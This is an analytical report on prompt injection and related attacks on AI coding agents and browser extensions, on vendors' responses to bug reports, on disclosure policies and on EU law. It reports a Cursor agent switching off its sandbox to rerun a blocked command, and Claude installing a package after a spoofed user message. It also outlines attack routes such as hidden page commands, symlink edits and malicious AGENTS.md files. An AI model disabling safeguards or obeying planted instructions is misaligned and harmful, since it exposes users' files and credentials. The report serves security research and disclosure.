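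### Attackers who adapt

The calculations above apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then ran the finished versions on the newer models. A real attacker can install Claude Code, turn on auto mode and keep changing an attack until it works before using it on other people. The success rate of that attack may differ greatly from the average for a fixed set of attacks.

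Anthropic ran a more demanding test on its browser extension, using an attacking program that adapts its methods and gets 100 attempts in each environment.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than block Apollo's examples.

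The 7% is consistent with Trajectory Labs' zero because Apollo supplied the harmful actions and measured whether the classifier caught them, whereas Trajectory Labs' attacks first had to persuade Claude to act. If an attacker gets past Claude, the classifier is therefore a much weaker barrier than readers might infer from the zero.

Fernando Irarrázaval's 2026 public challenge did involve people who could change their approach. None of the roughly 6,000 emails they sent fooled his assistant, an OpenClaw installation. That is good evidence that amateurs now find Claude hard to fool, even without auto mode. The challenge also shows a disadvantage of repeatedly targeting one person. According to Willison, Google suspended the account after so much mail arrived.

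But Irarrázaval could tell his assistant never to follow instructions in an email, whereas Claude Code can't follow a similar rule about a project's files because programmers expect it to act on what it finds there. The inbox was also presumably full of attacks, which may have made the model more cautious than it would be with one hostile message among a hundred ordinary ones.

### Willison's response

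When auto mode first appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he remained unconvinced by defences that rely on AI, because their behaviour is not fully predictable. He pointed out that the default rules allowed Claude to install any package a project already listed, so auto mode would not stop an attack hidden in one of them. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses ordinary code to restrict access to files and network connections.

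The August results changed Willison's view of manual approval more than his view of auto mode's risk. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but he noted that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison was more cautious about injection. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him in an interview that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison had predicted a major disaster involving coding agents in 2026. He said he would love to be proved wrong but wanted more independent confirmation. He did not see how any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package whose instructions looked like a normal part of setting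 up a project.

His answer was to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode follows the same principle. Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but considers them "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. That fairly describes why many programmers avoid sandboxes, but it is a weaker reason for a vendor not to supply a usable one by default.

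### Later attacks and Anthropic's reply

On 26 August Rehberger published an attack that made Claude Code run malicious code in auto mode with Opus 5. The main version worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five in one configuration and four of five in another. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far above both upper bounds from the Trajectory Labs test. The two results are compatible because his attack was not among that test's 72 scenarios. The main weakness of a fixed test set is that it doesn't measure attacks outside the set.

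Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first presented this as a failure of Anthropic's protection against prompt injection. A reader of the discussion site Lobste.rs objected that Claude never followed an attacker's instructions. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", because the danger came from Claude's working environment. On that definition, Rehberger did not disprove Anthropic's claim about injection. The difference would matter little to a user whose computer ran the code, though, and Anthropic had presented auto mode as safer in general.

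In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A classifier that isn't given the agent's reasons can label stopping a program as destructive. Anthropic had accepted some loss of context when it hid so much from the classifier.

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, describes a clearer case of prompt injection in its *Exploit Brief*. It built a demonstration attack that can run code on a user's machine when Claude Code in auto mode, or Codex in its equivalent mode, checks outside software for security flaws. The attack worked against several Claude models, including Sonnet 5, which had resisted all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts. Because checking unfamiliar code is a normal use for these agents, this is stronger evidence than Rehberger's attack against any claim that Anthropic has solved the problem.

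Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary was operating system isolation combined with control of network traffic. Rehberger thought this did not fit well with advertising a 0% success rate. Crosley, a developer who writes a guide to Claude Code, thought the reply was honest but that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

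Crosley's reading is persuasive. The August post warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but it gave far more space to the zero result than to isolation. A user who accepted the new default would have had little reason to think that the real protection was isolation, which they still had to set up.

Isolation has limits too. Crosley cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that a useful agent needs some outside connection, so something still has to check what passes through it. A sandbox and a classifier can therefore complement each other, since the sandbox limits which connections exist and the classifier may catch some misuse of those that remain.

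In a 1 September release, Anthropic stopped auto mode from approving attempts to fetch cloud credentials or evade network restrictions unless the user has marked them as expected. Claude Code also began asking before it first reads files outside the project. Crosley notes that Anthropic did not claim either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the tester study or the Trajectory Labs evaluation, and Anthropic says the published data applies only to Claude Code.

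## Reports refused as expected behaviour

When Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on auto mode, it called the mode a convenience feature and said the real security boundary was elsewhere. Microsoft had similarly answered the second attack on Recall by saying the feature was working as designed. A vendor that replies like this is relying on its threat model. The researcher has to argue about what the product should prevent, because both sides largely agree on what it does.

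Forever Security, a firm that sells software for monitoring AI agents on employees' computers, was told twice in 2026 that flaws it had reported were expected behaviour. On 29 October it published flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that the report also serves as advertising but considers the technical details well documented.

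### Five built-in browsers

Coding tools now often include a browser so the agent can preview a website it is building or read documentation. An ordinary browser treats every page as untrusted, so a page can't run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides which address to display. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, all five vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make them more useful to the agent, and one of these rules failed in each product.

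| Product | What failed | Reported | Vendor's answer | State on 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could pass the agent a hidden command | 10 September | No reply | Fixed on 1 October, no advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Not reported before the fix | – | Fixed on 13 October |
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read any file | 27 July | No reply | Open |
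| VS Code | A local page could read any file | 10 September | Declined, because the user had trusted the folder | Open |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read any file | 23 July | Declined for the same reason | Unclear |

In the file-reading attack, a developer downloads a project that looks like a financial report and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant follows the project's instructions and offers a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicks it, a script in the page searches the disk and sends files to the attacker. Forever's researchers collected login keys and access tokens from their own test machine this way, and nothing visible happened on screen.

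In this theft, the model only follows the project's instructions to pass on a link, and the browser then fails to confine the page. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore fix the flaw in ordinary code, without solving prompt injection.

Cursor's flaw involved prompt injection. A web page showed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again without being told to by the page. The attack depended on the model and did not work every time. In Copilot, the researchers put GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form, and the agent also received the false address.

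Codex and VS Code still appear vulnerable. Cornelißen found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code on 28 October or for Codex on 29 October, and neither company appears to have announced one since.

### What a developer agrees to by trusting a folder

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project's folder. On this view, a developer who answers yes has accepted the risk of whatever the project's files do.

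That argument has some merit. Developers who trust a project usually run its code, which can already read any file they can. An attacker who has persuaded someone to trust a malicious project may not need a flaw in the browser. Vendors also need to limit what they treat as a vulnerability, or researchers could report every harmful program that a user chose to run.

However, VS Code and Claude Desktop both tried to restrict a local page to its project folder. This check would have little purpose if trusting the folder meant giving its contents access to the whole disk. It failed because it covered the page but not a web worker, a background script that a page can start. Forever had therefore found a flaw in a safeguard that the two companies had chosen to build. Codex had no such check, so OpenAI could argue that it had never promised one, but it did not answer the report.

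Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, argues that the trust prompt gives users "zero protection" because everyone clicks "Trust". "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable," he told Help Net Security. He gave no figures, and "everyone" is surely too strong, but Anthropic's own evidence of approval fatigue suggests that many people don't stop to think about such prompts.

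The prompt would be a weak safeguard even for careful people. Developers often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is any good, so they have to answer before they have read it. VS Code asks whether they trust whoever wrote the files in the folder, and someone could reasonably say yes without expecting a report in that folder to read their login keys from another folder. The same report couldn't do this in an ordinary browser.

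Weizman advises companies to list every project their developers have trusted and search each project's HTML files for the pattern in Forever's technical report. That is a lot of work, and the search might miss a slightly altered attack. Cornelißen suggests not opening other people's local pages in the built-in browsers of Codex and VS Code until the vendors fix them. This is easier to follow, and people who preview pages elsewhere can still use an agent to write and run code.

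Forever came out 49 days after the report to Microsoft and 94 days after the report to OpenAI. Microsoft had little reason to expect a longer wait, since it had declined to fix the flaw and there was no fix to wait for. OpenAI had slightly more than the customary 90 days. Forever could have given users Cornelißen's advice without the details of the attack, but companies searching their projects would not have known what to look for.

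### Noma Security's report one day later

Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed on 24 July. Cornelißen calls the two reports identical. Noma's report was probably about the flaw it later published as SneakPeek, and if so, the two reports overlapped but were not the same.

The SneakPeek flaw affected the preview pane in the part of Claude Desktop that runs Claude Code. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains that the pane blocked scripts in HTML files smaller than 256 KB. It opened larger files by a different route, where neither the script block nor the local-file filter worked. An attacker could hide a script in a long report on a project's tests. If a developer asked Claude to review the report, the pane displayed it automatically and the script could read files elsewhere on the computer. Noma's attack needed only that request,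 whereas Forever's needed a click on a link.

The two attacks became more alike after Anthropic's first repair. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Anthropic blocked the direct way of reading files, and that Noma then used a web worker to get around the repair. Anthropic rated SneakPeek 8.7 out of 10 and released a fuller fix, which Cybersecurity360 dates to August.

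Forever's attack also relied on a web worker. If its July report described the same method as its October publication, Anthropic had received and rejected a report of the weakness in its first fix before making that fix. Forever named only Codex and VS Code as still vulnerable in October, so the August fix may also have stopped its attack on Claude Desktop, but neither company has said so.

The user's trust in the folder does not explain why Anthropic treated the reports differently. Noma's victim also downloads a stranger's project and asks Claude to work on it, and presumably trusts the folder first. Anthropic may have cared about the missing click, since clicking a link is at least an action by the user. Two reviewers may also have judged similar reports differently, which can easily happen when a company hasn't publicly stated exactly what trusting a folder permits.

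### Approval of an edit to the wrong file

Anthropic cited the user's trust as a reason to reject a report from the security firm Wiz. In 2026 Wiz found a flaw, which it called GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. The flaw depends on symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A malicious project can include a link with a harmless name that points to a sensitive file outside the project. When the agent edits the link, it changes the sensitive file, which can give an attacker control of the computer.

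According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Claude noted in its reasoning that the file was a link to its own settings, but Claude Code's approval prompt showed only an edit to an ordinary project file. Anthropic rejected the vulnerability report because the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit.

This argument is weaker than the one about Workspace Trust. Users who approve an edit to one file have not agreed to change a different one, and they can't judge the risk if the prompt shows the wrong file name. Claude had already identified the real target, so Claude Code could have shown it.

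Amazon, Cursor and Google took the report more seriously. They rated the flaw as critical or high in severity and fixed it, and Amazon and Cursor each issued a CVE. In some products, user approval gave little protection. Amazon Q Developer changed the file first and then offered an "Undo" button. Windsurf wrote its changes to the disk before showing the buttons to accept or reject them, so the attacker might already have access by the time the user clicked "Reject".

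Anthropic refused the report but still changed Claude Code. It added a warning at about the time Wiz published, and versions from 2.1.173 onwards determine where a link leads. The change was good, but the refusal could limit its benefit, because a company that doesn't treat a flaw as a vulnerability may not tell people on old versions to update.

Anthropic also chose a warning as a middle course in 2025, when researchers reported some 30 flaws in AI coding tools. For one group of attacks, in which a prompt injection made an agent read a sensitive file, The Hacker News (2025) lists CVEs for Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie but none for GitHub Copilot or Kiro. It says Anthropic addressed the attacks in Claude Code with "a security warning". A warning is more useful than a private refusal because it reaches people who never see the researcher's report. But it leaves the behaviour in place,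 so its value depends on whether users can follow it and still do their work.

### Refusals that depend on who can reach the agent

Anthropic gave a different reason for closing a report on Claude for Chrome, the browser extension that the Washington researchers had warned against. In May 2026, researchers at Manifold Security told Anthropic that a malicious extension in the same browser could make Claude hand over the user's email, documents and calendar. One flaw let the extension fake a user's click, and another let it open Claude's side panel in a privileged mode that skipped the normal permission checks.

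Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail* reports that Anthropic reviewed both flaws within a day and closed the reports. Anthropic said an internal report already covered the fake click, and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the privileged mode. Independent researchers disputed the second claim. Both flaws could still be exploited in the 7 July version, after eight updates.

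A working demonstration should settle whether an outsider can reach the privileged mode. If the researchers are right, Anthropic has no reason under its threat model to refuse the report. The fake click is different because Anthropic closed that report as a duplicate, which means it accepted that the flaw exists. Users of the extension were equally exposed in both cases.

Anthropic accepted a similar report from Forever the same month. Claude Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to the agent in Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reports that a browser extension able to control the Claude website could use Dispatch to send that agent commands as if they came from the user, even if the agent was on another machine. For example, if an employee signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension on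 their home computer could run code on the laptop.

Forever tested this with four written prompts and a script that clicked the "Allow" buttons. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, the researchers sent a reassuring message in the user's name, and Claude installed it. The package only opened Calculator. Anthropic acknowledged the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. On 4 November, 174 days after the report, Weizman wrote that Dispatch was still "being retired".

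He also says the same attack works through two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork, because Anthropic designed them to let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. He argues that a logged-in session does not prove that the user authorised a command. If he is right about the other features, withdrawing Dispatch removes one route for the attack but does not fix the design flaw.

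### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In another case from October 2026, the researchers themselves said vendors had nothing to patch. Forever found a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with this name because developers use them to explain how to work on a project. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send the user's session tokens to an attacker.

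Forever says it stopped the attack before it did serious damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The researchers then reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code. They could not determine how the file arrived, but suspect that a compromised website made the browser download it, since browsers can save some kinds of file without asking. The malware was about two years old and had apparently gone unnoticed until then.

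If Forever's account is accurate, this was an attempt to use prompt injection against someone who was not taking part in a test. Such cases are still rare, but the evidence comes from a single company that sells protection against them.

Forever compares an agent that follows AGENTS.md to a browser that displays a phishing page, since both are doing what their makers intended. The firm advises people not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, to read any instruction file they did not write, and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on.

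The comparison is accurate about the model, which can't reliably distinguish whose instructions the file contains, but it is too generous to the vendors. Most browsers warn users about known phishing pages instead of simply displaying them. A coding agent could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or show the user any new one before following it. Microsoft took a similar approach when it blocked macros in files from the internet. An attacker could still hide an instruction file in a project that the user downloads on purpose, but a website could no longer plant working instructions without the user's knowledge.

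### When a refusal is fair

In most of these disputes, the vendor argues that users accepted the risk. That is a good defence only if the vendor documented the boundary before anyone reported a way across it. Users must also be able to see when they are about to cross it, and the product must still do its main job for users who stay within it.

Some refusals would pass this test. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission requests. Users have to choose it, they know what it turns off, and Claude Code works without it. Anthropic could fairly refuse a report that the agent, in this mode, runs commands without asking.

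Microsoft's refusal is harder to defend. Microsoft documents Workspace Trust, and developers see the prompt, but the prompt gives them little reason to think that a page in the project could read the rest of the disk. If Weizman is right, they also can't use the agent after saying no. Microsoft could remove the danger and keep the browser by extending its existing restriction on the page to the page's background scripts, so it seems to have little to lose by accepting the report.

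Anthropic's answer on GhostApproval is unconvincing because users couldn't see which file they were changing. Refusing to act on the Downloads attack would be unconvincing for a similar reason, even though vendors document that their agents read AGENTS.md. Users may not know that the file is in their Downloads folder, and few people need an agent to take instructions from there.

The test is less conclusive for Claude Code Remote Control. The feature is optional, and people turn it on so that they can direct an agent from somewhere else. But they have little reason to suspect that a browser extension on their home computer might be able to send commands to their work laptop. Anthropic could require approval on the laptop before the agent runs a command, but then the user would have to be at the laptop. Approval on the user's phone would preserve more of the feature's purpose, and a browser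 extension on another computer couldn't approve the command.

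## What disclosure policies and the law ask of AI vendors

A vendor can fairly refuse a report only if it has said in advance which reports it accepts, usually in its disclosure policy. These policies are voluntary in most of the world. Some vendors publish detailed rules for AI flaws, but more than a third offer no public way to report any flaw. In the European Union, a law that began to apply in September 2026 has made part of this system mandatory.

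### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They presented the study at USENIX Security in 2026. They chose the companies from Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories, to avoid relying on companies' own claims to be AI firms. They then looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

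Researchers found 168 documents in a review of 264 companies. Of those companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% (96 companies) had no public channel for reporting flaws.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by subject. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of the two then labelled the rest.

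Piao and colleagues classed 46 companies as proactive because these companies told researchers where to report AI flaws. They classed 115 as silent because their policies did not mention AI, and 103 as restrictive. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the nine proactive companies that gave researchers the most guidance. OpenAI, GitHub and Brave also counted as proactive but offered only a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues. Brave, whose staff had exposed the flaw in Comet, ruled "issues with models" ineligible under its policy.

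"Restrictive" is a harsh label for most of the 103 companies in that group, since 96 had no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. A company may still address AI flaws if its policy doesn't mention AI, as Cursor did when it fixed prompt injection flaws and published advisories for them. The study also measured what companies had published, which can differ from how they handle reports. Cline, for example, had a reporting channel but ignored Khan's report.

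### Why vendors accept prompt injection more often than jailbreaks

The study's figure of 71% for vendors that accept prompt injection reports is based on only 14 mentions of prompt injection across all the policies. Ten of those mentions put it in scope and four excluded it, so at most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, had explicitly agreed to consider such a report.

Jailbreaks were in scope much less often, in three of 11 mentions (27%). Harmful output was in scope in ten of 22 mentions (45%, although the paper also gives 42%).

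Part of the explanation is that these problems harm different people. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually attacks only their own session, which is one of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Prompt injection lets a stranger attack a user, as in Dana's case. Harmful output may involve no attacker, and Amazon said such issues could have "no clear application security impact" to verify.

Vendors most often accepted flaws that their policies described by the result, such as unauthorised access to data, with 29 of 32 such mentions in scope (91%). This supports the view that a company should treat a leak of customers' data as a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or hidden text. It also suggests that researchers will do better reporting what an injection achieved than reporting that the model followed the injected instructions.

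Some of the reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws also apply to prompt injection. Seven vendors said the behaviour was expected, five said they could not reliably reproduce it, and two said they could not patch it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability that needs a fix from an abuse risk that is "often inherent to product features". For such a risk, Google usually keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse. Prompt injection fits both categories, because the model's weakness is inherent but the vendor can often fix the route through which data leaves.

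Most of these rules were new when the study ended in August 2025. Google, for instance, published its first reward criteria for AI bugs in 2023 (Google, 2023). The study dates a note on prompt injection in Asana's policy to 2020, more than two years before Willison coined the term, so the date is probably wrong. An error would weaken the study's claim that vendors covered prompt injection sooner than other AI flaws.

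### What the four largest programmes accept

OpenAI had argued that model flaws did not suit a bug bounty because it could not fix them directly. But in March 2026, after the study, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers some of these flaws, including prompt injection by a third party.

The table compares OpenAI's terms with those of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A dash marks an uncertain detail.

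| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is prompt injection in scope? | Yes, if it hijacks another user's agent | Not named; jailbreaks are excluded | Yes, if it causes a listed security harm | Accepted in practice when it leaks or alters data |
| What must a report show? | A harmful action or data leak, at least 50% of the time | A working proof of concept | For example, a changed account or leaked data | – |
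| Does publication need consent? | Yes, under the 2023 rules | Yes, in writing | No, but Google asks for reasonable notice | – |
| Is there a safe harbour? | Yes, under the 2024 rules | Yes, if Anthropic judges the research to be in good faith | – | – |

OpenAI (2026) requires an attack to work "at least 50% of the time". This saves its staff from investigating attacks that worked only once, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can send a less reliable injection to thousands of agents. It is also hard to apply to attacks with success rates near 50%. If an attack works half the time and OpenAI tries it ten times, it has about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

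Researchers must use test accounts they own as the victims' accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The University of Washington's report on Atlas might qualify, since OpenAI could have kept the agent out of frames from other sites.

Reports appear to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says they are out of scope, but heise online's *Google* lists injections that the victim can't see and that change their account among the qualifying bugs. Both can be right if Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes but accepts those that change an account or leak data.

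Google offers up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 for reporting an attack that leaks sensitive data. Actual payments can be much lower. For example, Google paid Guan $1,337 for an attack that published a secret key.

Google also stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme on 1 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), because automated submissions, most of them invalid, had overwhelmed reviewers. Google promised an update in early 2027 and referred researchers to its other programmes. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-source agent tool may now have to work out which of those programmes covers it.

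Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations but does not mention prompt injection. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate programme for jailbreaks that work regardless of the question. A researcher with a prompt injection attack has to show that it exposes a flaw in Anthropic's code or infrastructure. Rehberger's report on Claude Code's network commands would meet this requirement, because Anthropic could fix the flaw by removing the commands from a list.

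Anthropic treats flaws in GitHub tools like those Guan and Meged attacked as "non-core" unless the flaws affect its more important assets. It may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, which could explain the size of Guan's payment.

Anthropic also pays only once for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. If it treated all prompt injection as having one cause, it would stop paying for new attacks, but it paid Meged for each bypass. In the same policy, it told researchers it was working on a broader fix for attacks that get past Claude Code's approval prompts. That partly answers Meged's complaint that bounties hide a common cause, although few users are likely to read a bounty policy.

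Microsoft revised its AI bounty rules more often than any other company in the Edinburgh study, mostly to refine its rewards. It also publishes a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Microsoft issued CVEs for EchoLeak and the flaw in Outlook, which shows that it treats some injections as vulnerabilities, but the Word attack shows that it is hard to predict which ones.

### Permission to publish

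The companies differ most on who decides when a researcher may publish. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI required researchers to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release. OpenAI's 2026 announcement does not mention publication.

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it forbids them to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability before they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who followed these terms could not share injections freely, as Bargury proposes, or follow Project Zero in publishing after 90 days if Anthropic failed to act. Anthropic does promise never to stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company.

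The policy is less clear about what happens when Anthropic rejects a report. If the company says there is no vulnerability, it has little reason to object when the researcher publishes the finding. A cautious researcher might still wait for written confirmation, so Anthropic could improve the policy by stating that researchers may publish rejected reports.

Google asks researchers only for reasonable notice. It also plans to publish some reports itself, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. These will be reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. Google will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw and at least seven days after notifying the researcher of the reward before publishing each one. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits.

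This should give researchers and other vendors more examples to learn from, but it will probably reveal few of the flaws that are hardest to fix. Guan's report earned far too little to qualify. The 30-day period would never start for an attack without a fix, unless Google counted blocking one route as a fix.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's product can breach its terms of service and sometimes laws against unauthorised access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, probably because companies with more developed policies were also more likely to have considered AI.

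Anthropic's safe harbour covers people who research and disclose flaws in line with its policy, and the company alone decides whether they acted in good faith. A researcher who publishes without permission could lose the protection. The safe harbour also doesn't stop prosecutors or other companies from taking action, which matters when an attack passes through several companies' systems, as Khan's did with Cline, GitHub and npm.

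Researchers also need protection for AI work that no bounty covers. By July 2024, OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, even though it did not pay for reports of them. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for many vendors, published a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt for AI testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

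In 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Suspension is a particular problem in AI research because testers may have to break a company's usage rules to show that a safeguard fails. A lawsuit is unlikely, but a researcher who loses access to the model can't finish the work.

In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed a standard report format, programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and a central body to pass reports to every affected company. A researcher with the full legal protection of a safe harbour may still not know whom to tell, and the central body would address that problem.

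### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several companies

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and other researchers presented in 2026, is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. Anyone can use it to report security vulnerabilities, safety problems and incidents that have already caused harm.

A researcher who finds that the same hidden instruction works on three companies' browser agents would first state on the form whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30.

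The researcher then names the affected systems and chooses from the recipients FLARE-AI suggests, such as the three browser makers, the CERT Coordination Center and public incident databases. The software sends each chosen recipient the same report in a format that people and programs can read. The researcher can instead download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers.

Existing forms vary widely in how much information they collect. OpenAI's vulnerability form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Longpre and colleagues also found that only Google and the CERT Coordination Center asked whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to. Vendors need to know this when deciding what to fix first.

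FLARE-AI would have saved work for Wu and colleagues, who had to contact 67 vendors. It might also have helped Khan, because a copy of his report would have reached a coordinator while Cline was ignoring the original. But FLARE-AI can't make a company read a report or agree that a flaw exists.

Easier reporting could also worsen the reviewing load that led Google to close part of its open-source programme. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. A form that can send one mistaken report to dozens of companies would add to this work. The structured questions should help recipients sort reports faster, but the developers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI saves reviewers time or leads to more fixes. They had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and changed the parts the researchers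 found confusing. Several organisations that receive reports have agreed to connect to FLARE-AI.

### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Some vendors now have to file reports with regulators, which FLARE-AI does not prepare. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It also covers processing on the maker's servers if the product needs it for one of its functions. The Act therefore appears to cover Claude Code, Comet and the ChatGPT desktop app. An agent that customers reach only through a website is more likely to count as a service outside the Act's scope.

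Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, including products already on the market. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

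A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't count. Microsoft would not have had to report Måløy's attack on Word, for example, because he knew of no real attacks that used it.

The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product. The unauthorised Cline release would probably have qualified if it had happened after September. Cline would then have had a day to send its first warning.

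The instruction file that Forever found in a customer's Downloads folder is a harder case. If it was a real attack on a coding agent, the agent's maker may have had to report it after learning of it. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it makes no general exception for expected behaviour. This would weaken any argument by the maker that there was no vulnerability because the agent did what it was designed to do.

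US law has no close equivalent for products like these. Securities rules adopted in 2023 do require listed companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. An attack that stole a few customers' files through an AI agent would rarely be large enough to count as material.

### Whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability"

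The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. They require manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. A company that breaches the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

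Read literally, this could exclude almost every current agent that reads outside content. The word "susceptibility" describes a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions well. Vendors know about this tendency, since OpenAI and Microsoft have both described it publicly. Plenty of evidence also shows that attackers could use it. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable.

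However, the Act applies this requirement on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and its general standard is security appropriate to the risks. If legislators had wanted to ban a whole class of products, they would probably have said so. A model's weakness also doesn't make every product that uses it exploitable. For example, an attacker who misled the model behind Firefox's summary button would gain little, because that model has no access to tools or private data.

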